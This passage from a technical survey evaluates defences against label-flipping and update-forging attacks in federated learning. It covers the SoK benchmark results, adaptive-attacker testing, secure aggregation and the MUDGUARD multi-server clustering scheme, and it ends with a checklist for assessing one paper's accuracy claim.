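The claim that Fed-RoSeC tolerates up to 80% corrupted data needs two qualifications. First, in a two-class task, fully inverted labels are as consistent as true ones, so once they form the majority, the server depends on the assumption in step 3. When the researchers replaced this step with a fixed choice that was right in about 71% of their experiments, the results were much worse at high noise. Second, the correction runs on the clients' own devices. A client that made honest mistakes will probably accept it, but an attacker has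 no reason to, and the final phase includes every client in the average. The experiments tested only malicious clients that accept the correction.

The simulated mistakes were also random, but real ones may not be. Clients that rely on the same antivirus scanner will miss the same new malware, and their shared errors could look like collusion.

### The SoK benchmark

Designers usually choose the attacks they test their own defences against. In the *SoK* benchmark, Zhang and colleagues ran 17 defences against 15 attacks under common settings. They trained LeNet-5 on MNIST and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, each with IID data and with non-IID data (β = 0.5). They used two training algorithms, one in which clients send an update after each step and one in which they train for longer first. This gives 2,040 combinations. Every client took part in every round.

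Seven of the attacks poison the data, and some of these also forge updates. On MNIST, label flipping was the weakest of the seven, with an average success rate of 26.6% across all defences. BadNets was the strongest at 73.3%. It is a backdoor attack that adds a small pattern to images and relabels them. On CIFAR-10, label flipping was the second weakest. These rates measure different kinds of error, so only large differences between them are informative.

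The other eight attacks forge or copy updates. Seven of them reduced average accuracy on MNIST to between 56% and 67%, compared with 91.5% under label flipping and 95.1% without an attack.

The next table shows some of the defences, with all figures in percentages. The success rates are averages over the seven data-poisoning attacks, and the accuracies under forged updates are averages over the other eight. DnC (divide-and-conquer) finds the direction in which the updates vary most and discards those farthest out along it. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which Shejwalkar and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 non-IID clients and no attack.

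| Rule | Success of data poisoning, MNIST | Success of data poisoning, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under forged updates, MNIST | Accuracy under forged updates, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 76.7 | 57.9 | 62.4 | 57.2 | 86.6 |
| Krum | 29.1 | 9.0 | 58.4 | 60.2 | 46.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 32.5 | 8.6 | 57.2 | 64.6 | 86.2 |
| Bulyan | 27.8 | 11.3 | 56.4 | 63.0 | 81.1 |
| Median | 42.4 | 54.5 | 72.5 | 68.8 | 84.2 |
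| DnC | 53.2 | 17.6 | 83.3 | 69.8 | 86.1 |
| FLTrust | 18.8 | 46.3 | 92.0 | 72.0 | – |
| FLAME | 22.2 | 17.9 | 76.6 | 67.4 | – |

Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan were the best defences against data poisoning on CIFAR-10, yet all three did worse than plain averaging against forged updates on MNIST. FLTrust was the best defence against forged updates on both datasets but let nearly half of the data poisoning through on CIFAR-10. FLAME performed most consistently. Every defence did worse on non-IID data (β = 0.5), and Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust method exists for such data.

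The benchmark can't show which defence is best against label flipping, because its tables average each defence's results over all seven data-poisoning attacks and LFighter is not among the 17 defences tested. FoolsGold failed to run on CIFAR-10 with the chosen settings.

It also does not give the accuracy lost to each defence when nobody attacks, only the average accuracy over all the defences. For CIFAR-10 clients that sent an update after each step, this average was 74.7% with IID data and 63.0% at β = 0.5. The drop of almost 12 points combines the effect of uneven data with the accuracy lost to the defences. The last column of the table gives some of the missing figures. On those data, Multi-Krum lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, Bulyan by 5.5 and Krum by almost 40, while trimmed mean and norm bounding did not lower it.

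The benchmark's combined score can also fail to reflect the accuracy lost by using a defence. The score is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without attack, plus 1, minus the attack success rate. If both accuracies come from runs with the same defence, a defence that halves both leaves the ratio unchanged, so the loss doesn't lower the score.

### Stronger attackers

A weak defence can look strong if it is tested only against simple attacks or only on an easy dataset. *Decoding FL Defenses* surveyed 50 papers on defences. About 40% tested only simple attacks, such as label flipping, and about 30% used only MNIST, on which models resist poisoning fairly well without any defence.

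A label-flipping client follows the normal training procedure on mislabelled data and doesn't adapt to the server, so stopping it doesn't show that a defence can stop an attacker who tries to avoid detection. In the benchmark, Multi-Krum's results show that success against label flipping may carry over poorly to forged updates, and FLTrust's show that success against forged updates may carry over poorly to label flipping. A thorough test therefore includes both attacks.

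A test of a defence should also include an adaptive attacker, one that knows the defence. The researcher gives the simulated attacker the server's rule and thresholds and lets it search for the most harmful behaviour within its means. Operators can't count on keeping a defence secret, because designers publish their methods and attackers can watch how the shared model responds to them. A defence that fails this test is inadequate, but passing is weaker evidence, since a better attack may exist. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the researchers tried to find one.

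An attacker can know the defence without knowing everything else, such as the honest clients' current updates. Chen and colleagues object to attacks that require these updates, because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest client and might then miss the deadline for its own update. Researchers who report a test need to state exactly what the attacker knew.

### Secure aggregation and MUDGUARD

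Some systems use secure aggregation because an update can reveal a lot about a client's data. This hides the individual updates that most detectors need. In one common design, pairs of clients agree on random numbers that cancel in the sum. For example, clients A, B and C might have updates of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.5 for one parameter. A and B agree on 7, which A adds and B subtracts, and B and C agree on 3, which B adds and C subtracts. The server receives 7.4, −3.8 and −3.5, which add up to the correct total of 0.1, but it can't tell that C pushed the parameter down. It also can't compute the median of the original updates, measure the distances between them or cluster them.

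Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms, of which seven support secure aggregation and three offer a robust aggregation rule such as Krum. Only IBM FL and Flower are listed with both, and an operator may not be able to use the two features together.

*MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tackles this conflict by having several servers group updates that none of them can read. It assumes at least three servers, fewer than half of them malicious.

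1. Each client trains, adds random noise to its gradient and keeps only the sign of each number, as one bit per parameter.
2. It splits each bit into random shares, one per server. A 1 might become 0, 1 and 0. The bit is 1 if the number of 1s among the shares is odd, so a server that holds one share learns nothing.
3. For every two clients, the servers jointly count the positions p in which the signs differ, out of d parameters, while p itself stays split into shares. The cosine similarity of the two sign vectors is 1 − 2p/d. If three signs out of ten differ, it is 0.4.
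4. The servers compare the clients' lists of similarities and reveal only which pairs are close enough to belong together. DBSCAN turns these pairs into clusters.
5. The servers add up the updates within each cluster and return each total only to that cluster's members, who can check it against hashes that the clients published.

The servers never decide which cluster is malicious, so the method doesn't need an honest majority of clients. But it doesn't produce a single shared model, so a company that wants one model for new users still has to choose a cluster. An honest client with unusual data may end up nearly alone in its cluster, where it learns little from other clients and contributes nothing to the other clusters' models.

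Hiding the updates also increases training time and communication. In a round of training ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, MUDGUARD took 48 seconds and 5,909 MB of communication, compared with about 24 seconds and 758 MB for ordinary federated learning. Detection is also less accurate, because the signs of gradients contain less information than full gradients. When 60% of clients reversed their MNIST labels, MUDGUARD placed 7.6% of honest clients in a malicious cluster, while a version with full gradients and no encryption placed 1.3% there.

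### Reading one claim

Wang and colleagues state that MUDGUARD's accuracy averages about 0.8 points below that of FedAvg without an attack, even when most clients are malicious. The table shows how this claim fares against a short checklist that can be used for any paper on label flipping.

| What to check | What they report |
|---|---|
| Malicious fraction | 60% by default, 50% to 90% in the main results |
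| Flip rule | Reversal of all ten classes |
| Spread of data | No β. Ten groups of clients, each receiving 50% of one class by default and between 10% and 90% in other runs |
| Sampling | None, since all clients take part in every round |
| Undefended mean | Included, and it fails once half of the clients are malicious |
| False exclusions | Given for each attack and dataset, but not by the classes a client holds |
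| Repeated runs | Ten per setting, with averages but no spread in the main results |

The 0.8-point gap in the discussion of the MNIST results is for four attacks that don't include label flipping. The gap for label flipping and two forging attacks together is 2.5 points. In the individual MNIST results, the gap for label flipping alone is about one point on average and 4.3 points with 500 clients. The headline figure of 0.8 points is therefore close for label flipping in most settings but not in the largest federation.

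The comparison is fair. The reference run used only as many clients as the attacked run had honest ones, so it shows what perfect detection would achieve. The undefended mean also collapsed, which confirms that the attack was strong enough to test the defence.

The high malicious fraction suits a claim about malicious majorities, but it also raises the detector's precision. With a detection rate of 92.9% and a false-exclusion rate of 7.6%, 95% of the clients the detector puts in malicious clusters are malicious when 60% of all clients are. If only 1% of all clients were malicious, the same rates would give a precision of 11%. The rates could change with the malicious fraction, so 11% is only a rough guide to precision in a large federation.

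Overall accuracy is a suitable measure for a label-reversal attack, but the tests include no attacks that flip labels from just one class to another. The data split is also fairly favourable to a clustering defence, because no class depends on only one or two clients. Each class has a group of clients that specialise in it, and by default the other groups share half of its examples.

The claim is credible for a consortium in which every member trains in every round, attackers invert all their labels and several members hold each class. For hospitals that treat rare diseases, the most useful further test would be a one-pair flip of a class that only two or three clients hold. The test should measure recall on that class and how often the defence assigns honest clients that hold it to the wrong cluster.
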